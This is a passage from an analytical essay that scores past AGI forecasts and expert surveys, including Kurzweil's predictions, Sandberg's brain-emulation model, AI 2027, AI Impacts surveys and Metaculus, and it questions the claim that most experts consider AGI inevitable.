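Vinge's forecast, which Walsh quotes, is harder to score because he predicted the means to create an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, not the system itself. No such system existed in 2023, but a defender could say that computers were already fast enough and only the right program was missing. Vinge also wrote that he would be surprised if such a system were created before 2005 or after 2030. The end of 2030 is therefore a better date for judging him, because that prediction is about the system itself.

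Moravec had more success because he was predicting hardware. He estimated that a brain performs about ten trillion operations a second. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a machine of roughly that speed for about half the price he had expected, but nobody knew how to program it to think like a person. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, explain that forecasting AI from faster computers works only if AI needs no new ideas. People are fairly good at predicting steady work, such as the yearly improvement of chips, but much worse at predicting insights. Mathematicians, for example, seldom try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem.

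Kurzweil's 2029 forecast has unusually precise terms because he has a $20,000 bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. The rules specify a panel of judges and two-hour interviews. Someone using a shorter test could say that Kurzweil has already won, since Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 percent of five-minute conversations. Kurzweil's 2045 forecast has no comparable rules. He expects the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote, and nobody knows how to measure that.

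### Kurzweil's scores for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book contains many predictions for 2009 and 2019, so he has a longer checkable record than almost any other futurist. Armstrong divided the 2009 predictions into 172 statements, which nine volunteers graded on a five-point scale from true to false. Other volunteers graded them separately through the website Youtopia. Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the percentages.

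| Predictions for | Judge | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil, first count | 102 of 108 (94%) | – | – |
| 2009 | Kurzweil, second count | 127 of 147 (86%) | – | – |
| 2009 | Armstrong's volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | Armstrong's volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Part of the gap between Kurzweil's scores and the volunteers' comes from how each counted predictions. For example, a book might make four separate predictions that come true and four that fail because they all depend on a technology nobody invented. Counting every prediction separately gives four out of eight, or 50 percent, while counting the four failures as one mistake gives four out of five, or 80 percent.

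Kurzweil also interpreted his own words generously. He seems to have counted a chip with several processors as several computers, and to have called something common if people could buy it at all. The volunteers may have erred in the other direction by marking predictions false because they had never heard of the technology. Some statements were too unclear to grade. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, Armstrong's call for volunteers, could not work out what a statement about employees' learning meant.

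The volunteers' scores are more credible than Kurzweil's because they had less at stake, but the 12-point difference between the two groups shows how much a score depends on the judge. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own record. He argued that even 30 percent was far better than chance, because most of the statements were specific enough to be wrong in many ways.

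The comparison with chance is too easy, however. Armstrong did not compare Kurzweil with an informed person who extended the trends of 1999. Such a person could also have predicted that a human underclass would still be an issue, which was the statement Armstrong's volunteers rated most accurate for 2019. The statements also overlap, since anyone who was right about the speed of chips would be right about laptops and supercomputers too. The 172 statements therefore amount to far fewer than 172 independent tests.

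The lower score for 2019 could mean that Kurzweil sees the direction of technology correctly but expects changes too soon. Most of his 2019 predictions should then be true by 2029 if he is ten years early, or by 2039 if things take twice as long as he thinks. A rising score would only weakly support either idea, because most of the predictions stay true once they come true, so the score will tend to rise anyway. Some will also come true for reasons unrelated to his theory. For example, his prediction that most teaching would happen at a distance was false in 2019 but true for a while in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

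Kurzweil's software predictions may have been more accurate than his others. A commenter on Armstrong's first assessment noticed that speech recognition and translation apps had arrived roughly as Kurzweil described, while carbon nanotube computer chips had not. His forecasts of virtual reality that could fool the senses failed badly. AGI is mostly a software problem, so this pattern is slightly in his favour, but it is based on one reader's impression rather than a count.

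### Is AI always twenty years away?

Well-known forecasts are easy to cherry-pick because people remember the embarrassing ones, so Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used a larger collection. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level machines. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the middle of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave a 50 percent chance.

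The predicted dates were often fifty years apart. The largest group, 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones, expected AI to arrive 16 to 25 years after the forecast was made. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were no different from non-expert ones, and that current forecasts looked just like the 15 that had already failed. They also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support it, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

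The finding about experts came from a spreadsheet error, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. One column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument, but Armstrong and Sotala read it as recording whether the forecaster was an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec therefore appeared among both the experts and the non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the forecasts again by the forecaster's occupation.

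| Group | Forecasts 10–25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Predicted dates clearly differ between groups, though some groups are very small. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the collection, in which the median predicted date in statements made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. This doesn't show that AGI researchers know more. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, and exciting forecasts are easier to publish. AI Impacts (2015) estimates that these effects make the dates in public statements too early by less than a decade.

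The comparison with failed forecasts has a different flaw. Shorter forecasts come due sooner, so failed forecasts should look shorter than the whole collection even when nobody's habits change. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000 someone made three forecasts, of AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, six of the nine forecasts would have failed, and half of those six would be ten-year forecasts, compared with a third of all nine. Armstrong and Sotala found that failed forecasts look like the whole collection. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that, if so, the later forecasts must differ from the earlier ones. Armstrong and Sotala's comparison is therefore not good evidence that modern forecasters repeat old mistakes.

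Forecasts made before and after 2000 put AI at similar distances in the future, although the six made before 1980 were all unusually optimistic. Someone with real information about AI's arrival should predict a shorter wait as it gets closer, but a sensible person without it could keep giving the same answer. If AI has a 3.4 percent chance of arriving each year, the median wait is twenty years, and it is still twenty years after a decade of waiting. The similarity suggests that forecasters learned little from the progress of those decades about how close AI was. It doesn't prove that they chose dates far enough away to avoid embarrassment.

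*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five predictions in detail, including Kurzweil's. It found that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than unaided judgement. When a prediction based on a model fails, other people can see which assumption was wrong.

### Sandberg's forecast for brain emulation

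Anders Sandberg built such a model for whole brain emulation. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assumes that an emulation of a human brain becomes possible when its slowest ingredient is ready:

arrival date = the latest of (hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date).

A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and counts the outcomes. Sandberg generated 100,000 possible futures in this way.

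- For the hardware date, the model draws the level of detail an emulation needs and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It then finds when computing becomes cheap enough.
- For the scanning date, serious research begins at a random time in the next 30 years and typically succeeds about ten years later.
- The neuroscience date is when researchers can turn a scan into a working model. It has the same starting point but a much wider spread, because Sandberg found it the hardest to estimate.

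The results depend heavily on how computing improves. In his main version, Sandberg fitted an S-shaped curve to past data, in which improvement eventually levels off. He also tried an older set of data and a plain exponential curve.

| Computing trend | A quarter of successes by | Half by | Three quarters by | Futures in which hardware is never good enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, main data | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% |
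| S-curve, older data | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% |
| Exponential | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None |

The dates cover only the futures in which emulation arrives. If futures without emulation are included, the median in the main version falls between 2064 and 2080. With the older data there is no median, because more than half of the futures never produce an emulation. Even these figures assume that emulation is possible and that scientists can solve the problem of interpreting a scan. Sandberg did not estimate the probability of either.

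Robin Hanson praised the model on his blog, Overcoming Bias, but found it very implausible that the cost of computing would soon stop falling permanently. His objection is good, but removing the limit does not make the predicted date of emulation earlier. With an exponential curve, which has no limit, sufficient hardware is certain to arrive, but the median moves to 2115 because the curve follows the slower long-run trend instead of the rapid progress after 2000. The choice of data and curve alone therefore shifts the median by 56 years.

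Events so far cannot refute the overall forecast, because its main version gives emulation only a 2.4 percent chance before 2040. Its assumptions are easier to check. Wellcome's *Scaling connectomics* proposes mapping the wiring of a whole mouse brain within 10 to 15 years. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, so the assumed average of ten years to scan one looks optimistic. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, reports Wellcome's estimate that human checking of the mouse map alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, but Sandberg's model puts no limit on the scanning budget.

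The model may also overstate the importance of computers. Hardware was the last ingredient to arrive in 56 percent of its successful futures, while *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier to better models. That shortage may not be the last barrier to be overcome, but it makes the futures in which neuroscience comes last more plausible. Sandberg warned that in those futures success could come suddenly after a long period of little apparent progress. He also wrote that the predictions should be taken "with a great deal of salt", since the model mostly combines his own guesses.

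### AI 2027 and other recent forecasts

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI's near future, in 2021. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, praises its accuracy but lists some errors. Kokotajlo predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. Predicting events too late is unusual in the history of AI forecasting. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen. The blog's author later worked with Kokotajlo on another forecast, so this assessment is not independent.

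That forecast was *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, in which AI systems become superhuman programmers in March 2027 and superintelligence follows within a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, reports that the quantities it could measure had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The group later raised its estimate to about 75 percent.

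The scenario had superhuman programmers arriving just 23 months after publication, so a somewhat slower pace would delay them by only about a year or less. At 65 percent of the predicted pace they would arrive in about March 2028, and at 75 percent in November 2027. These dates assume that the remaining steps are no harder than the ones already taken. Progress could fall well short of the scenario and still be much faster than almost anyone expected a few years earlier.

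Some of the individual grades are hard to interpret. The scenario received a low grade for how much AI speeds up AI research, but one of the graders explained in a discussion at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had revised its estimate of the starting level. For example, if the group had expected the speed-up to rise from 1.15 to 1.30 and now believes it rose from 1.00 to 1.18, the gain measured from the old starting point is only a fifth of the predicted gain, even though the estimated rise is larger than predicted. The same discussion shows that revenue was ahead of the forecast while company valuations had been behind, and averaging the two hid the difference.

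The scenario was also not quite a forecast. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. Lifland also said that adding detail made the story more useful but less likely to come true as a whole. By the rules above, *AI 2027* does well on wording and deadlines but poorly on independent judging. The group deserves credit for publishing a result that counted against it, which Kurzweil rarely did in his self-assessments.

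Members of AI Futures Project have continued to revise their views. In 2026 the group reported that Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, after faster progress than he had expected. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is reasonable, but anyone judging a forecaster's record has to score every version. Otherwise the forecaster can change the date every year and cite only the version that turned out best.

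Dario Amodei's dated claims range from nearly untestable to fairly specific. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but could also take much longer, a claim that no outcome would contradict. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, but he did not say whose code. Six months later this was plainly false for the world's programmers as a whole, though Amodei said it was true inside Anthropic and at some other companies.

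His company went further and told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. A reader of jessicata's *2025 in AI predictions* pointed out that this could mean matching a prize-winner's work over hours or days, a much lower standard than making a prize-winning discovery. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates the claim in a checkable form and gives it a chance of about 6 percent. That estimate will receive a Brier score of 0.0036 if the claim proves false and 0.88 if it proves true. Anthropic stated no probability, so nobody can score its forecast in the same way.

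Several bolder forecasts for 2025 have failed. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, which *2025 in AI predictions* grades as mostly false. Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous mathematical problems with a million-dollar prize each. None did, so his Brier score is 0.36. The programmer Victor Taelin predicted that his own company would have AGI by the end of the year, defined as a program that proves theorems as well as he does. He was wrong too, but his forecast is more useful than Musk's because his definition made the outcome clear.

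### Predictions of what machines would not do

Sceptics' predictions should be judged by the same rules. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and former director of MIT's AI laboratory, is one of the few sceptics who have made this easy. On 1 January 2018 he published predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, with deadlines as late as 2050. He began grading them in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) and planned to continue every year.

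Many of his predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, such as 2048 for a robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog. Such a forecast can be proved wrong at any time before its date but cannot be fully confirmed until then. The fact that it has not failed by 2026 is therefore only modest evidence for it, and the same is true of Kurzweil's forecast for 2045.

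Brooks, who grades his own predictions, also expected the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027. ChatGPT, which set off the boom in language models, came out on 30 November 2022. The prediction could generously be counted as correct, but ChatGPT came out a month before the period began, and language models are themselves a form of deep learning.

Other sceptics' predictions have failed more clearly. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of something very hard to program, but six years later Google announced that its experimental cars were driving on public roads. ARC Prize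 expected people to keep exploring new games more efficiently than AI, but that prediction held for about six months.

These failures show that forecasts of what machines can't do are also unreliable, especially for closed tasks. The failures are weaker evidence that AGI is near, because the machines often succeeded in ways nobody had considered. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that only a program with general intelligence could beat everyone at chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. Hofstadter wrongly assumed that the task required general intelligence. Anyone who treats success at a single difficult task as proof that AGI is close makes the same assumption.

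## What expert surveys and forecasting panels show

A single forecaster may be eccentric or unlucky, so researchers also survey large groups and combine the answers. None of the surveys listed on one company's website found that most AI experts consider AGI inevitable. News reports on this research often make that claim, which seems to come from that website.

### The "most experts" claim

AIMultiple is a technology research company that also offers to automate its clients' work with AI agents. Its principal analyst, Cem Dilmegani, maintains a web page that collects predictions about AGI. The May 2025 edition, *When Will AGI/Singularity Happen?*, states that "According to most AI experts, AGI is inevitable". The November 2026 edition, *AGI/Singularity*, repeats the claim in almost the same words and cites no survey for it. Its section on why experts believe AGI is inevitable gives Dilmegani's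 own argument. He argues that human intelligence is fixed and machine intelligence is growing, so machines will overtake people unless machine intelligence has a hard limit. Growth alone doesn't guarantee this, as Walsh's example of ever smaller improvements shows.

The November edition lists 11 surveys with more than 6,000 participants. As Dilmegani describes them, they asked when AGI would arrive, not whether it was inevitable. One from 2019 let people answer "never", and 21 percent did. Dilmegani's February 2026 edition lists 32 respondents for that survey, so about 25 people expected AGI at some point and seven did not, but expecting AGI is a weaker claim than calling it inevitable.

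Another survey on the list came closer to measuring certainty. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts for the year by which human-level AI would be 90 percent likely. Of their 170 respondents, 28 answered that it would never be that likely. Dilmegani lists 550 participants, which is roughly how many people Müller and Bostrom invited.

News coverage has repeated mistakes from the page along with the claim. The February 2026 edition gave 2040 as the date from a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, but the survey's result was a 50 percent chance by 2047. Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* reported that the surveyed researchers expected AGI "by 2040 at the latest", treating a date with even odds as the latest possible one. It also called AGI "a matter of when, not if". Popular Mechanics covered the same analysis in an article that Mediastreet reposted.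 Another Live Science feature, *AI is entering an 'unprecedented regime.' Should we stop it*, says that experts tend to agree the singularity is coming, but names no survey. Ben Goertzel, whom the feature interviews, considers AGI inevitable and runs a company that aims to build it.

Surveys better support a weaker claim, that few AI researchers think AGI is impossible. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that when the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026, four (3.9 percent) said nobody could build AGI. But 52.4 percent thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough, and 22.3 percent thought it already existed. The survey supplied a definition of AGI, so the researchers disagreed about whether existing systems met it. In a 2025 survey of 475 people, mostly academics, 76 percent thought that scaling up current methods was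 unlikely to lead to AGI. Someone who thinks AGI needs a breakthrough that hasn't happened yet may still expect it, but has little reason to call it certain.

### Asking whether, and then when

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 the panel considered both whether AGI will come and when. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

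- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance, with a median year of 2047.

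Dilmegani's November page reports the 2050 date but leaves out the 80 percent. Multiplying the chance for each date by 80 percent gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the chance reaches 50 percent in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly. The typical expert on the panel therefore thinks AGI is likely this century but sees a one in five chance that the panel will not recognise it by 2100.

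An AI that matched the average employee in every office job would not meet this definition, so these dates should be later than forecasts for a weaker kind of AGI. A footnote in the same post describes a different standard, in which AI beats the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

Asking what the panel will agree on gives the question a clear outcome even though researchers have no accepted test for AGI, but the answers are easy to misread. In 2025 the panel forecast what share of its members would say, in 2030, that AI progress had been slow. The answer was 28 percent, which the institute first reported as a 28 percent chance of slow progress. However, a forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate would still answer 28 percent if they expected that share of the panel to call it slow. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal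 Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises the question's wording, and the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected its report. The AGI question avoids this particular problem because it asks for the probability that a majority of the panel will agree.

### How AI Impacts surveys researchers

AI Impacts has run four large surveys since 2016, inviting people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that almost all the questions stay the same between rounds, which makes the answers easier to compare.

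AI Impacts conducted the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the details. AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in any of six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent, compared with about 21 percent in 2016. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after excluding people it had invited by mistake.

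AI Impacts turns the replies into a single date in three steps:

1. Some respondents name the years by which the event will be 10, 50 and 90 percent likely. Others give the probability that it will happen within certain numbers of years.
2. Analysts fit a smooth probability curve to each person's answers.
3. They average the curves and find the year in which the average reaches 50 percent.

An average forecast may not match any respondent's opinion. If half the respondents give AGI a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2042 and the other half give it 10 percent, the average is 50 percent. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in its panel's forecasts and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest, neither of which a single date shows.

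| Asked in | Respondents | 50% year for all tasks | Years ahead | 50% year for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | Late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

In the first six years the date for all tasks hardly moved. It then became twelve years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey and gives the first change as thirteen years, which implies a date of 2060 in the 2022 survey.) These respondents have clearly changed their minds, unlike many forecasters in earlier decades, who kept predicting that AI was about the same number of years away.

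AI Impacts published the survey answers that produced the 2042 date 21 months after collecting them, so they don't reflect anything researchers learned from the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

### All tasks and all occupations

One date column shows when respondents expect unaided machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the other shows when they expect every occupation to be fully automatable. A job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every job. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in the latest round it is 56 years later.

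The occupations question asks when occupations will be automatable, which could be long before any employer automates them. It therefore does not require economic deployment, although Sarma and colleagues suggest that this requirement makes it harder to satisfy. AI Impacts randomly chose which question each respondent answered, so differences between optimists and pessimists are also unlikely to explain the gap between the answers. Perhaps the word "occupations" makes people picture particular jobs, such as surgery, and the obstacles in each. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large, though different definitions and ways of asking may contribute.

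The same survey could therefore support a headline about 2042 or one about 2098. A writer could reasonably choose the earlier date because the question behind it sounds more like AGI, but respondents who had thought carefully about one question should have given a similar answer to the other. The gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view and formed one when they read the question.

Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of a question can also shift the date by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. People tend to give later dates when they estimate the chance of AGI within a fixed period than when they name the year in which it becomes likely. Framing had an extreme effect in a Forecasting Research Institute survey on human extinction by 2100, where the median answer was 5 percent when people gave a percentage, but about 1 in 15 million when they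 gave odds and saw examples such as the chance of a lightning strike. The effect should be much smaller for questions about AGI, since few involve such tiny probabilities, but it is still a good reason not to treat these answers as precise.

### How group forecasts have turned out

AI Impacts also asks about narrower milestones, and some of those forecasts can be checked within a few years. Patrick Levermore scored the 2016 forecasts in early 2023. By his count, the experts had expected nine milestones by then and ten had occurred. Their Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have earned by giving every milestone a 50 percent chance. Moving all their dates earlier or later by a factor of 1.5 would have made the score worse.

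Despite that near balance, the forecasts included large errors in both directions. In 2016 the respondents expected AI to write good high-school essays in about 2026, but language models could do it by 2023. They also expected robots to fold laundry as quickly as a shop assistant by about 2022, but robots could not do so by then. In the 2022 survey, respondents expected AI to write simple Python programs in about 2027, which was several years too late.

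The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, is a harsher test. Superforecasters and experts made forecasts, debated them and revised them, finishing in October, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Four of the questions about AI had known outcomes by the summer of 2025, and the institute published the probabilities that participants had given to those outcomes.

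| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, and the superforecasters did worse on every one. Although the four outcomes are related, they show that people with excellent records in forecasting politics can still make large errors about AI.

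Forecasters in later panels knew about ChatGPT but still underestimated progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of the hard problems in a programming benchmark in 2026. The institute says recent results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

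In the spring of 2026, when METR's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate stood at 1.5 hours, the panel's median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. In less than three weeks, the time horizon had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months.

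The same experts' median forecast for reaching eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Going from 3.1 to 8 hours takes about 1.4 doublings. METR's estimates of the doubling time for its 50 percent horizon range from 89 to 207 days. At those rates, the measure would reach eight hours between September 2026 and February 2027. Either the experts expect a sharp slowdown, or they did not extrapolate the trend.

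Panellists revise their views gradually. The panel rates AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters.

### Why Metaculus dates moved later

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, which it combines and updates continuously. In February 2026 its forecasters expected the first "weakly general" AI system on 21 February 2028, according to Dilmegani. By 26 July the date listed on Metaculus was six months later, 23 August 2028, while the best score on ARC-AGI-3 had risen from under 1 percent to 30 percent over the same period. The forecast for a more capable "general" system moved from 2031 at the end of 2024 to April 2033 in February 2026, then to October 2032 in July.

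These changes do not mean that the forecasters thought AI was getting worse, because the date depends partly on whether anyone runs the required tests. The question about weakly general AI requires one system to pass several, including playing an old video game and a type of Turing test from a contest that no longer takes place. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* identifies different problems with Metaculus's definition of AGI. The definition requires robotics, which has lagged behind, so meeting it may be harder than automating remote office work. But it doesn't require carrying out long projects or having new scientific ideas, so an AI could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

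Forecasters may also have learned that general ability follows good test results more slowly than they had thought. If so, moving the date later was a sensible response to progress. But it also means that a Metaculus date is not a measurement of how capable AI is, and that not every change in it is news about AI.

### From the next year to the next 25

Accurately predicting next year's benchmarks is some evidence that a forecaster understands AI, but it is only a weak reason to trust their forecasts about AGI.

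Almost nobody has a forecasting record over such long periods. AI Impacts asked its first questions in 2016, so its 25-year forecasts cannot be scored before 2041. A little evidence comes from world politics, where Philip Tetlock and colleagues in 2023 scored forecasts that reached up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The researchers had deliberately chosen things that change slowly, whereas runaway technological growth would be rapid.

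Forecasters usually start from a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases that shows how often something happens. AGI would be a unique event, so they have to choose a class, and the choice can decide the answer. One possibility is to count the years since AI research began in 1956. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for events that have not happened yet, estimates the chance that one will happen in the next m years after n years without it as

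m / (n + m + 1).

With 70 years past and 24 left until 2050, this gives about a 25 percent chance of AGI by then. Another approach is to count difficult tests that AI systems failed at first. AI systems have passed most of these within a few years, which would make AGI by 2050 look almost certain. Both reference classes include real cases but no previous AGI.

Large samples do not solve the problem, because respondents read the same papers, use the same AI systems and hear the same company announcements. If individual estimates are typically off by σ years, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the average of n estimates is typically off by

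σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Suppose individual errors have a standard deviation σ of 20 years and the number of respondents n is 1,580, as in the latest AI Impacts survey. If the errors are independent, the average is typically off by about half a year. If the correlation ρ between them is only 0.25, the average is typically off by about ten years, and adding respondents barely reduces the error. Nobody knows the true correlation, but the sudden shift in forecasts after ChatGPT suggests that shared news strongly influences them.

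People who answer may also differ from those who don't. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers replied to the 2023 survey at similar rates, but they couldn't compare opinions about AGI because AI Impacts doesn't know the opinions of people who didn't reply. People who work at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the latest survey, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to invite. Metaculus seems to have the opposite bias, since its AGI questions attract people unusually interested in AI.

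Forecasting benchmark scores is also different from forecasting AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. But someone can expect rapid benchmark progress and still put AGI decades away because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to the rest of human work. Epoch gives Ege Erdil as an example. If benchmark scores keep exceeding forecasts, that is evidence against late AGI forecasts that relied on slow benchmark progress, but not against Erdil's.

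Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong competitive record on shorter-term questions, is cautious about AGI. According to Dilmegani, in January 2026 its members gave a 10 percent chance that AGI would arrive that year, 50 percent by 2041 and 90 percent by 2164. That leaves a 10 percent chance that AGI will arrive after 2164 or never.

Sarma and colleagues reviewed the methods of AGI forecasting for RAND, an American research organisation. Large language models wrote most of the first draft, with people directing and checking the work. The review identifies several missing pieces besides forecasts with known outcomes:

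- independent checks of the most influential models, comparable to those for climate and economic models
- tests that remain useful after developers start aiming at them
- continuous information about what AI systems can do, since yearly surveys may be too slow
- forecasts that depend on decisions, such as how an arrival date would change under a different investment policy

The review also cites the shift towards earlier dates in surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power as encouraging, and treats these as independent methods whose agreement strengthens the evidence. But they are only partly independent, because people who answer surveys know about the growth in computing power, and people who bet on AGI read the surveys. Their agreement is good evidence that AI has advanced faster than people expected, but weaker evidence that the new dates are right.

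### What expert opinion is evidence of

AI researchers know far more than the public about what current methods can do and where they fail. Surveys show that many of them think AGI could arrive within the lifetimes of people now alive, so this belief extends beyond enthusiasts and company heads. The surveys also show that company heads expect AGI unusually soon. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of AI leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

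The surveys add less to the case for AGI than one might expect from the number of respondents, because researchers form their opinions mostly from evidence that others can examine too, such as time horizons and test results. Someone already persuaded by METR's measurements should not become much more confident on hearing that a thousand researchers were persuaded by them too. Surveys are most useful for learning what researchers know from experience and have not published, but most surveys record a predicted date without the experience behind it.

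No survey of this kind can show that AGI is inevitable. Grace and colleagues reported a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2047 on the condition that "science continues undisrupted", so respondents had to set aside war, economic collapse and anything else that would halt research. Even if every respondent had answered 100 percent, they would have agreed only that AGI will come if nothing stops the work.

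## From likely to inevitable

AI Impacts asked researchers to assume that science continues undisrupted. Someone who calls AGI inevitable has to show that this assumption will hold. Better AI systems can reduce doubts about the technology, but they are not evidence that wars, laws, shortages or changes of mind will never stop the work.

I. J. Good, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom gave the best-known arguments that machines which could exist will exist. All three attached conditions, which are easily lost when others repeat the arguments. For example, Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) keeps Good's condition that the first ultraintelligent machine must be docile, but Chalmers and Sandberg leave it out when they quote Good.

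### What Good, Chalmers and Bostrom claim

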